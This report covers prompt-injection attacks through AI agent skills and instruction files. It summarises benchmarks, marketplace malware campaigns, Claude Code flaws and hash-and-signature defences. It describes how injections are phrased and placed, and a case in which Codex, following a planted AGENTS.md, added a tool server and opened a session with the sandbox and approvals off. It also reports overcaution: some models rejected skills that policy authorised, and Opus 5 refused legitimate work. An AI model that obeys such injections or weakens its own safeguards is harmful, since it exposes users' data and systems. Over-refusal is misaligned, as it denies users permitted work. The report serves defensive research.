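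Checking the skill before installation has the same difficulty. Schmotz and colleagues asked seven models whether they would recommend each skill. The models recommended 88.2% to 98.5% of the clean skills and 4.4% to 35.3% of those with an injection. Even when a policy authorised the injected action, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the skills and GPT-5.2-Codex only 4.4%. These three models were the strictest overall, and they would have rejected legitimate skills at a firm with such a policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro struck the best balance, recommending 10.3% of the skills with an injection and 63.2% when a policy authorised the injected action.

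Newer scanners are better at finding the suspicious line. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Sonnet 5 that found the added text in all 345 controlled test cases. But they treat a finding as a sign of risk, not proof of an attack. The test measured whether the scanner located the change, so someone who knows the firm would still have to decide whether the backup was proper.

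An agent could avoid judging intent by following a fixed rule, such as asking the user before it sends any file. That would catch the theft if the agent recognised that the script sends files. It would also interrupt the firm that wants its backups.

Five of the eight models tested carried out more than 40% of the plainly harmful injections. Missing context doesn't excuse these results, because a model can tell from the text alone that it should refuse. For example, no company policy could justify encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals.

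### Warnings, filters and wording

Many attacks still work even with a precise warning. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ran 139 cases from Skill-Inject on Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. They compared two kinds of warning with a filter, a second copy of the model that reads the skill and gives the agent a cleaned version.

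| Protection | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| General security policy of 48 rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Filter that cleans files as the agent asks for them | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Filter that rewrites the skill beforehand | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The agent had been told which action was forbidden and still attempted it in 23.0% of cases, which suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. Real defenders don't know the exact attack in advance, so this is about the lowest rate that warnings of this kind could achieve for this model.

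The filters did better, probably because the agent never saw most of the hostile lines. But the filters read each file without knowing what the user wants, and the tests counted every injected action as an attack, so the tests don't show whether the filters would leave an approved backup instruction in place. The filter that rewrote skills beforehand also removed about half of the presentation skill's text, which might matter for tasks the tests didn't include. Task completion fell by five or six percentage points when Fujinuma and colleagues used the filters with NVIDIA's Nemotron model.

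These figures also depend on how the attacker phrases the instruction. On 43 cases chosen because they were vulnerable to rewording, the original wording succeeded 55.8% of the time. The rate rose to 81.4% when Fujinuma and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several versions worked, including translations. The filter that worked while the agent ran reduced this rate to 18.6%, and the one that rewrote skills beforehand reduced it to 39.5%. A language model found three of the rewordings by automated search, so a low success rate for one fixed wording is less reassuring.

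GPT-5.2 was among the more resistant models in Skill-Inject, but Mecca and colleagues cite an attack generator, POISE, that succeeded against it in Codex 89% of the time on 25 Skill-Inject tasks. POISE fits a single plausible instruction into an existing procedure. It succeeded only 16% of the time on 27 tasks from another benchmark, so the surrounding skill and task also matter.

The placement of an instruction can also affect whether an attack succeeds. The October 2025 demonstration worked equally well from the skill's description and from its body. In Skill-Inject's larger test, adding a sentence to the description, which the agent reads at startup, raised the average attack success rate for three models from 26.1% to 43.7% when a warning was in force. Trying five positions within the body also found weak spots that a single attempt missed, but changing the user's task made little difference.

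Moving the harmful action into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. The agent often ran the script without opening it, so the model could not detect the harmful code.

### SkillSafetyBench and the choice of agent program

Skill-Inject tested each model in only one agent program, so it can't separate the model's effect from the program's. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) ran some models in more than one program. It has 155 attack cases built on 47 ordinary tasks. The attacker can alter the skill's instructions and the files around them, such as helper scripts, settings, reference documents and the agent's saved memory, so the scores cover more than hostile text in SKILL.md.

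Each case has its own checking program, which looks for particular traces in what the agent leaves behind, such as private data in a finished document or a false entry in the memory file. Three experts reviewed every case and its checker. Unlike a language model judge, a checker always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. But it can miss harm that its designers didn't anticipate, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to diffuse failures.

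| Agent program | Model | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
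| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

Moving GLM-5.1 from Codex to Claude Code cut the attack success rate by 16.8 percentage points and slightly improved the model's work. The same move made almost no difference to MiniMax-M2.7. The agent program can evidently matter a lot, but its effect depends on the model. Opus 4.6 ran only in Claude Code and the GPT models only in Codex, so the wide gap between them could come from either the models or the agent programs.

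Opus 4.6 completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-5.5 while falling for far fewer attacks, so a model can resist attacks and still be useful. Attacks also interfere with ordinary work. On 60 cases with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the agent completed 50.0% of the original tasks without tampering and 31.7% under attack.

Attacks that used misleading context, such as false examples or references, succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that redirected the software running the agent's code. The lower rate seems to conflict with Skill-Inject, where scripts helped the attacker. The results probably differ because Skill-Inject's scripts looked like ordinary steps in the skill, whereas the redirection attacks required more noticeable changes to the software around the task.

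Jin and colleagues also tried two light defences on 60 cases. Written rules about what to trust lowered the attack success rate in Codex, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. In Claude Code, automatic guardrails blocked several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall attack success rate.

### Models released since mid-2026

Results for newer models are scarce. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model ran in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent program that works with many models. The 450 attack cases cover nine routes into the agent, one of which is skills, and the overall rates combine all nine.

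Attacks succeeded in 58.8% of runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49.1% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% on Opus 5. The averages for the three agent programs differed by at most 5.4 percentage points, so the model mattered much more than the program here. While building the benchmark, Kuang and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded in at least two of three trial runs, so the rates would probably be lower for a random sample of attempts.

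A language model also scored each run from 0 to 10 for the harm done. Attacks through skills averaged 3.68, the third highest of the nine routes, behind MCP servers (4.31) and command execution (3.90). This suggests skills remain one of the more dangerous routes on current models, although the score measures harm rather than how often attacks succeed.

Opus 5's low rate came with fewer completed tasks in two of the three programs. It completed 73.3% of users' tasks in Claude Code, but only 30.0% in OpenClaw and 26.9% in Codex, where the other two models completed more than 60%. Kuang and colleagues attribute its resistance partly to safety mechanisms that often refuse or interrupt risky operations, and these may also have stopped some legitimate work.

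## Can an injection change the agent's skills and settings for good?

Most of the attacks described so far end with the task, because the next session starts with a fresh context. But an agent that can write files may leave changes on disk, and these last until someone finds and reverses them.

Take the accounting firm's presentation skill again, with an attacker's backup instruction in it. The instruction could have three effects:

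- It steers one task. The agent uploads the presentation it is editing, and nothing carries over to the next session.
- It changes what the agent reads in later sessions. The agent adds a line about backups to its standing instructions, so it keeps uploading files even when it isn't using the skill.
- It widens what the agent may do. The agent edits its settings so that uploads no longer need the user's approval.

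If an injection changes only the agent's instructions, the user can still refuse an upload when the agent asks, but a change to the settings can let the agent upload without asking.

None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The same model behaves normally for everyone else, and restoring the original files restores the agent's behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that do change the model, through poisoned training data or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so restoring the agent's files would not repair it.

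### Where a change can persist

The simplest place for an injection to make a lasting change is a standing instruction file. AGENTS.md began as OpenAI's format for Codex, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and several others then adopted it, so one altered file can steer several products. Claude Code has its own format, CLAUDE.md, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that since September 2026 it also reads AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. Claude Code looks in the folder where the session starts and in every folder above it, so a file high up on the disk can affect many projects. Li and colleagues point out that the agent has no basis for telling a line the user wrote from one that a skill inserted.

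An injection can also add a line to a saved skill that the user wrote or has already reviewed. The line has no effect until a task matches the skill. That might take weeks, and by then the user has little reason to connect the effect to the injection.

Settings files differ from both because the agent program, not the model, reads them. The program applies a setting every time, whereas a model may ignore a hostile line in AGENTS.md. Depending on the product, settings can approve commands in advance, switch off safeguards, or send the agent's requests to a different server. They can also add a tool server, whose start-up command the program may then run in every session. That server's tool descriptions enter the model's context, where they can poison or shadow other tools.

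Some products also keep a memory of earlier conversations, often on the provider's servers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, from August 2026, describes an attack by the security company Varonis that combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory to leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Users generally can't hash or lock memory stored on a provider's servers, so the provider has to protect it.

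Deleting the malicious skill removes only its own folder. Any lines it added to AGENTS.md, edits it made to other skills and tool servers it registered remain. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that removing a malicious skill is not enough. Restoring every file may not be enough either, because a login token the attacker has copied keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

### The Claude Code flaws

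A project can include its own Claude Code settings file so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up. Anyone who can edit the project can therefore change how Claude Code behaves for everyone who opens it. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, a dialog asks whether to trust it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point described three flaws that made this dialog much less useful than it looked.

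The first flaw Donenfeld and Vanunu reported involved hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. They added a hook that opened the calculator. The hook ran as soon as they accepted the dialog, even though the dialog's wording had suggested that Claude Code would ask before running anything. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025. The other two flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software flaws.

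CVE-2025-59536 let a project run commands through Claude Code before the user had time to read the trust dialog. A project can list MCP tool servers for Claude Code to start, and starting one runs a command. Claude Code should have asked the user first, but the project's own settings could approve the servers in advance. Anthropic fixed the flaw in September 2025. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

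CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a customer to Anthropic's service. A project's settings could direct Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent the first requests, which included the key, before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025 by blocking all network traffic until the user agrees, so versions released since then should be safe from it.

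ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists severity scores of 8.7 for the tool-server flaw and 5.3 for the leaked key. The lower score may understate the harm to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one stolen key could let an attacker access and delete any file in a workspace that several developers share.

These were ordinary software defects. The attacker didn't have to deceive the model, because the program acted on the settings by itself. Anthropic could fix two of the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer. This gives the user a chance to refuse, but a user who trusts a malicious project can still run its commands. No such fix exists for an agent that follows a hostile line in AGENTS.md, because agents are meant to follow that file, just as they are meant to follow skill files.

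### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack on one of the company's customers through an instruction file instead of a software defect. The company said its monitoring software stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

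Forever Security demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page makes the browser save a file with a name and contents the page chooses. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, cautions that this doesn't show how the real file arrived. David also reports a test by the news site BleepingComputer. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack then needs the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, but Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

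The researchers ran the attacker's text file on Codex, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the package. They ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts. It first added a tool server to the settings for the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project. It also started a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach.

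The file was a long document that looked like routine engineering guidelines. Markovic reports that the agent refuses a short request to install the package, which fits the earlier findings that plausible text works better than a bare order.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction to send the agent's requests through another server, presented as the company's internal gateway. The agent made the change in about half of the attempts, and the server then received the user's login token. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code ran the attacker's code in the same session in only about a fifth of attempts. The rates for Codex and Claude Code aren't directly comparable because the attacks used different files and had different aims.

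The redirected address is the same setting that Donenfeld and Vanunu used. Anthropic's fix prevents a project from using it before the user trusts the folder, but it doesn't prevent the agent from writing the setting itself after the session has started, as happened here.

Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so it benefits if the risk looks large. It reports that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, but those customers seem to be companies, and the share of individual employees who do so may be much smaller.

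The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents did what their developers built them to do. As of 27 October, Cornelißen had no statement from either developer. The company is right about AGENTS.md itself but probably overstates its case, because a developer could treat Downloads as untrusted by default or stop an agent from editing its own settings without separate approval.

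### A replaced skill in Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with an organisation's documents and messages. It keeps each user's skills in their OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration by the security company Altered Security of what can happen when someone else gets into that storage.

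The victim was a fictional finance chief whose agent had a skill that summarised newsletters from her private Gmail account. The attacker tricked her into granting access to her Microsoft account and replaced the skill file in her OneDrive. The new version still produced the summary, but it also collected personal details from her email, including a password, her home address and a credit card number, and saved them to OneDrive, where the attacker could read them. The attacker had no access to Gmail and got the data only because the agent had access. The agent's safeguards did not block this, apparently because the agent was only saving a file to the user's own storage.

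The attacker here edited the skill directly with stolen access, not through an injection. The demonstration shows how much a changed skill can do, but not that hostile text can make Cowork rewrite its own skills. It also took a lot of trial and error, and the speaker said it had worked for roughly two months. Microsoft was introducing further data protection in Cowork at the time, and Heil reports no other response from the company.

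### Protecting the agent's own files

Three remedies directly address changes like these. A monitor can record hashes (often called checksums) of the approved instruction files, skills and settings, then check them before each session. An administrator can mount the files read-only, so that programs in the agent's environment can open them but not write to them. The agent program can also ask the user to confirm any change. The table applies each remedy to the cases above, based on how the remedies work rather than on tests.

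| Change | Hash check at startup | Read-only mounting | Confirmation by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page saves AGENTS.md to Downloads | Catches it only if the check rejects files that have no approved hash | No effect, because the browser writes the file | No effect, because the agent doesn't make the change |
| Codex adds a tool server to its settings | Catches it before the next session | Prevents it | Prevents it if the user refuses |
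| An intruder replaces a Cowork skill | Catches it if the intruder can't alter the stored hashes | No effect, because the intruder writes to OneDrive directly | No effect, because the agent doesn't make the change |

The hash check covers the most cases, but it detects a change only after it has happened. Codex installed the package soon after editing its settings, so a check at the next startup would have come too late to prevent the installation. The approved hashes also have to be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can write, or an attacker can update them to match the new file. Signatures on published skills can also reveal later edits, but a user's own settings file normally has no publisher to sign it.

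Teams revise their AGENTS.md files regularly, so legitimate edits will also cause mismatches. Someone has to decide whether to approve each new version. Heil recommends treating skills like code, with owners, reviews and a record of changes, which would at least give that person something to compare the edit with.

Read-only mounting works even if the attacker has fully deceived the model, as long as it applies to every program the agent starts. Codex's second session ran without the sandbox, so a rule enforced only by the sandbox would not have applied to it. Read-only mounting also stops the agent from saving useful notes or improving its own skills, which some users want it to do.

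Of the three, only confirmation has a figure in these cases, and it is rough. Cornelißen credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the settings change in half of the attempts. But Claude Code often refuses such changes itself, and the figure doesn't separate those refusals from the effect of the prompt. It also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would approve the change. The file described the new address as a company gateway, and a user may not know whether the company has one.

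## How common are malicious skills outside the laboratory?

So far, most of the evidence has come from researchers' own tests, which show what a hostile skill can do but not how often people come across one. Published counts for skill marketplaces range from about 0.3% of skills to nearly half, mainly because they count different things:

- A weakness is a feature that someone could exploit. Suppose the accounting firm's presentation skill always fetches the newest version of a helper program. An attacker who takes over that program can then reach the firm, although the skill's author meant no harm.
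- A malicious skill is one that its author wrote, or someone altered, to do harm. The presentation skill with a thief's backup instruction is an example.
- Harm occurs only if someone installs the malicious skill and the attack then works.

Some malicious skills give the model hostile instructions, while others carry ordinary malware in a bundled script, which could do its damage without any AI. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL, part of a security company, built a skill that appeared to make GIF images. According to Li and colleagues, its bundled script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, which is real ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment). The model never received the script's code. Li and colleagues list this among real-world incidents, but it was a demonstration by researchers.

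### The January 2026 scan

The most widely cited figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found at least one weakness in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They had collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, then dropped duplicates, near-empty skills, skills not in English and skills whose source had disappeared.

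The scan first used pattern-matching software and a set of open-source detectors to search each skill for warning signs, such as hidden text, stored passwords or commands that download and run code. These tools flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed those in full, and 8,126 remained flagged.

To measure the scan's error rate, two security researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand and found weaknesses in 63. The scan caught 52 of the 63 and wrongly flagged eight skills. Its precision (the share of flagged skills that had a weakness) was 52 out of 60, or 86.7%. Its recall (the share of weak skills that it caught) was 52 out of 63, or 82.5%. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 7,000 of the flagged skills had a weakness and the scan missed another 1,500. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the true share would be about 27%. Liu and colleagues give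 a range of 23% to 30%, which also allows for variation in the model's verdicts between runs.

These error rates apply to weaknesses, not malice. Liu and colleagues write that 5.2% of the skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but that is a stronger claim than their method supports. They gave each pattern a fixed severity in advance, and the high tier includes fetching and running a script from the internet, which many legitimate installers do. They also acknowledge that the scan can't reliably distinguish malicious code from carelessly written code.

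Hostile instructions made up a small part of what Liu and colleagues found. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was relying on outside software without a fixed version, which appeared in 156 skills. The four prompt injection patterns appeared 98 times in total, even though the researchers had deliberately included extra examples of rare types such as prompt injection. But the scan may have missed some malicious skills, because it left out 7,353 skills whose source had already disappeared, and platforms may have removed some of those for being malicious.

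### Later counts

Later studies often give a broad figure for skills that look risky and a much lower one for skills that seem malicious. *Technical Report*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), gives both figures and was published for the security company Snyk in February. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, covers ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, as it stood on 31 May 2026. The largest count is from the antivirus company ESET and covers the first half of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

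| Source | Skills examined | Broad figure | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% with a weakness | Not separated |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical issue | 76 payloads, or 1.9% if each was in a different skill |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 37.8% suspicious | 206 skills, or 0.3% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | About 2.8% suspicious | Over 3,000 skills, or 0.3% |

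The share of skills flagged as suspicious seems to depend heavily on the scanner. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Such high shares could mean many malicious skills or many false alarms.

There is good evidence that scanners raise false alarms. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026), NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 39 of one company's 53 skills and advised against installing 15. Almost all of the 15 were official plugins from the agent's own vendor. The test was small and did not use the scanner's language model stage, but a company that blocked every skill the scanner advised against installing would have lost much of its standard toolkit.

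Scanners also often flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector with a pattern-matching program and with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about seventy antivirus engines. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner. They therefore decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. GPT-5.5, a language model that received the scanners' results, produced almost all of their final labels.

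The two largest studies both put the share of malicious skills at about 0.3%. ESET sells protection, so it benefits if the threat looks large, while the OpenClaw Foundation benefits if its marketplace looks safe. Because these incentives conflict, the agreement is some evidence that the figure is roughly right, but the studies used different methods and both probably missed some malicious skills. ClawHub's figure also covers only skills still public on the day of the snapshot.

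In October 2026, VirusTotal published the third part of its series *From Automation to Infection*, an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. The company's follow-up, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, 2026), covers hidden instructions, which are one reason any count of malicious skills may be too low. The malicious share of submissions could also be much higher than the share on a marketplace, since people may submit a skill because it looks suspicious.

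The share of listings that are malicious is also a poor guide to the skills people use. To address this, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) samples 6,309 listings from the middle of the popularity range on two marketplaces, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody installs. At least half of the 2,392 publishers had a single listing in the sample, while the largest had 266. One prolific publisher can therefore shift a marketplace's rate considerably, as happened on ClawHub in early 2026.

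### ClawHavoc

In late January 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026). By 5 February, another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts. One account had published 677 of them, or 57%.

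Li and colleagues report that the attackers gave their skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills installed malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows and macOS computers. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

Koi's audit found that 11.9% of skills were malicious. Bitdefender estimated about 17% for the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Both figures describe a small, new marketplace during an attack. Dividing Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills by Koi's total of 2,857 would not give a valid share, because the two companies counted at different times and the marketplace was growing quickly.

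Several other sources agree that a large attack took place. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported that the service had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. Koc and colleagues accept that the attack affected ClawHub, but cite Koi's counts (341, later 824) instead of giving their own.

ClawHub then added four checks, which Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes. The marketplace searches for dangerous code, looks for signs of injection in SKILL.md, has a language model assess the skill, and sends the skill to VirusTotal. Tencent considers these checks effective against crude attacks like ClawHavoc, where the malicious commands were in plain view. The lower share of malicious skills on ClawHub in May is consistent with that view, but the marketplace had also grown more than twentyfold, which would have lowered the share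 anyway.

### The July 2026 campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a later campaign on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the software company Vercel, in which the attacker was more patient. On 2 July the attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, an AI tool, and republished it under a nearly identical name. The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July but were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys.

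This was a rug pull, and loading skills in stages helped hide it. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent was meant to open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone who read only the main files would not have seen the harmful instruction.

By 2 August the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills. Zenity Labs states that these are not separate users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. The true number could be far lower for several reasons:

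- The total adds up several skills. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installations and all six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. This suggests that people usually installed the six as a set. If that continued, 1.7 million installations would mean about 280,000 installations of the set.
- One person or company may install the same set many times, for example on automated build servers.
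- Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean skill files.
- An agent that never opened the set-up guide would not have followed its instructions.
- Some installations may have been fake. Li and colleagues classify the campaign as one that involved manipulated rankings. In February, researchers at Mitiga Labs had inflated the download count of their own test skill on the same marketplace.

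The count shows that the skills were prominent, since they appeared on the marketplace's list of trending skills throughout July, but we can't tell from it how many computers ran the malware.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents and announced the findings alongside a free scanning tool. But others confirmed parts of the account. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their code within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Amazon's scanner and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within an hour. The malicious skills, by contrast, stayed up for about three weeks, which suggests that checks on skill marketplaces lag well behind those on older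 software indexes.

Zenity's press release for the scanning tool (Zenity, 2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and had more than 250,000 installations. The same doubts apply to that number.

### Hostile instructions or ordinary malware?

Both campaigns used skills to deliver ordinary malware. In the July campaign, the skill's text got the agent to fetch the program that did the stealing. Zenity reports that more than 30% of the dangerous skills it found used agents in this way. A few targeted the agent itself. One included a command for the agent to change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

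Ordinary malware also seems to be more common on ClawHub than attacks made only through a skill's text. VirusTotal, which mainly looks for malware in bundled files, flagged 150 of the 206 skills labelled malicious. SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the actions it requests, flagged only 14. The comparison is partly circular, because GPT-5.5 was given the scanners' results before it labelled the skills. Text-only attacks are also probably undercounted, because scanners detect known malware much more easily than a malicious instruction presented as a plausible backup step.

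Attackers have little need for such subtle methods while ordinary malware still gets through. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company AIR Security reported in November. Fake versions of popular coding skills carried a Windows program that installed malware. One of these fake skills was still listed on skills.sh with passes from three security audits. AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories containing the malware, but 413 were forks (copies of other repositories).

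### Evidence of actual harm

These studies count skills, repositories or installations, not victims, but there is some direct evidence of harm. In the November campaign, the attacker used a stolen login token to put the malware into 20 genuine developers' repositories, so at least one account had been compromised. Zenity Labs ran the July skills in an isolated environment and saw the attacker's server deliver the program and collect planted credentials. This shows that the attack worked, but not how often it succeeded on real computers.

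People do install skills from strangers. A fake skill that AIR Security made as a test in June 2026 reached more than 26,000 agents. Removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't uninstall it, because each user has a separate copy of its files. Li and colleagues note that the format has no way to revoke those copies, so the July skills may still be on some computers even though the marketplace removed them.

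## How do hashes, pins and signatures protect skills and tools?

In the July 2026 campaign, the attacker's skills were harmless for their first six days on the marketplace. Anyone who pinned one during those days would have kept the harmless version, because the malicious set-up guide changed the folder's contents. Few users could have done this without extra software, since neither the skill format nor MCP's core specification includes such a pin.

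### Approval by name

As with skills, a user's approval of a tool is usually tied to its name, not to a specific version of its content. According to *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), an MCP application may ask for the user's approval when it first encounters a tool, but it typically doesn't recheck the full definition before later calls.

In a rug pull, someone changes a tool or skill after the user has approved it, so that the old approval covers new behaviour. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, a wallpaper tool requests internet access and permission to change the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's server, alters it to upload the user's financial documents. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the program doesn't ask the user to approve it again. According to DZone, Microsoft's security team explained in June 2026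 how just rewording a tool's description can redirect an agent while each of its calls still looks normal.

Name squatting means publishing a tool or skill under a trusted name, or a similar name that could be mistaken for it, so the user approves the wrong thing from the start. Bhatt and colleagues call this "tool poisoning", a term most other researchers use for manipulative text in a tool's description. They imagine a copy of a document scanner with the same name, description and claimed maker. An application that finds both scanners might show the user two identical entries, or drop one as a duplicate and keep the fake.

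Version-bound approval protects against rug pulls by pinning a tool or skill to the contents the user approved. It does little against name squatting, where the user needs evidence of who published the tool. A signature can supply that evidence. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues for a stricter default, in which the program that loads a skill treats it as untrusted code until someone has verified it.

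### The specifications in late 2026

Neither standard requires approval to be tied to a specific version. In the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, a tool's definition can include a name, title, description, icons, annotations, and input and output formats. It has no field for a version, hash or signature, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no such addition in the July revision.

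The July revision does require a server to state how long an application may reuse its list of tools, which is five minutes in the specification's example. After that the application can fetch the list again, but the specification includes no instruction to compare the new descriptions with the ones the user approved.

A proposal called SEP-1766 would change this by making servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from a project that builds controls for MCP servers, records that the proposal was still open on 1 May. It was not on the MCP project's list of adopted proposals in late November. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, and the MCP project wants proposals final two and a half months before a release, so any proposal on signing or hashes would have to be settled by mid-January to be included.

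The skill format defined in Agent Skills' *Specification* requires even less, only a name and a description. A version number appears only in an example of optional metadata, as free text that the author may forget to update or deliberately leave unchanged. The project's validation program checks whether the header of SKILL.md is well formed, but not whether anyone has altered the skill.

The nearest thing to a built-in check is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension that lets a server supply skills along with its tools. The working group that maintains it says it became final on 13 September 2026, shortly after Arcade, a company that runs MCP gateways for businesses, described the draft. The server lists a SHA-256 hash and a size for each file in a skill, so an application can check the files before saving them. If the server generates a skill on request, it can mark the files as dynamic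 instead. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, every extension is optional for applications and stays off until a developer enables it, and the working group can't dictate how applications behave.

The hashes in this scheme come from the same server as the files. An application can use them to detect a file that was damaged or altered in transit, but a server that swaps in a malicious skill can publish new hashes to match. The maintainers make the same point about a draft extension for transferring files. To detect a rug pull, the application has to save the hashes at approval and check later versions against them. Arcade names one agent program, fast-agent, that checks skills against their hashes and refuses any file that doesn't match.

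OpenAI's plugins also support the extension, but OpenAI copies each skill when a developer submits the plugin, so later changes on the server don't reach users. Arcade counts this as a shortcoming, because live updates were the draft's main attraction. But it also prevents a server from secretly replacing a skill after OpenAI has copied it.

### The check, step by step

A full check of a skill has six steps. The publisher carries out the first four, and the user's software does the rest.

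1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the folder, including scripts and reference material.
2. It writes down each file's path and hash, sorts the list by path, and hashes the list. The result, `d`, is one fingerprint for the whole folder.
3. It signs `d` with the publisher's private key, which gives the signature, `sig`.
4. The publisher distributes the matching public key, `PK`, by a route that an attacker doesn't control. A key that arrives in the same download as the skill proves very little, since a forger would simply include a different key.
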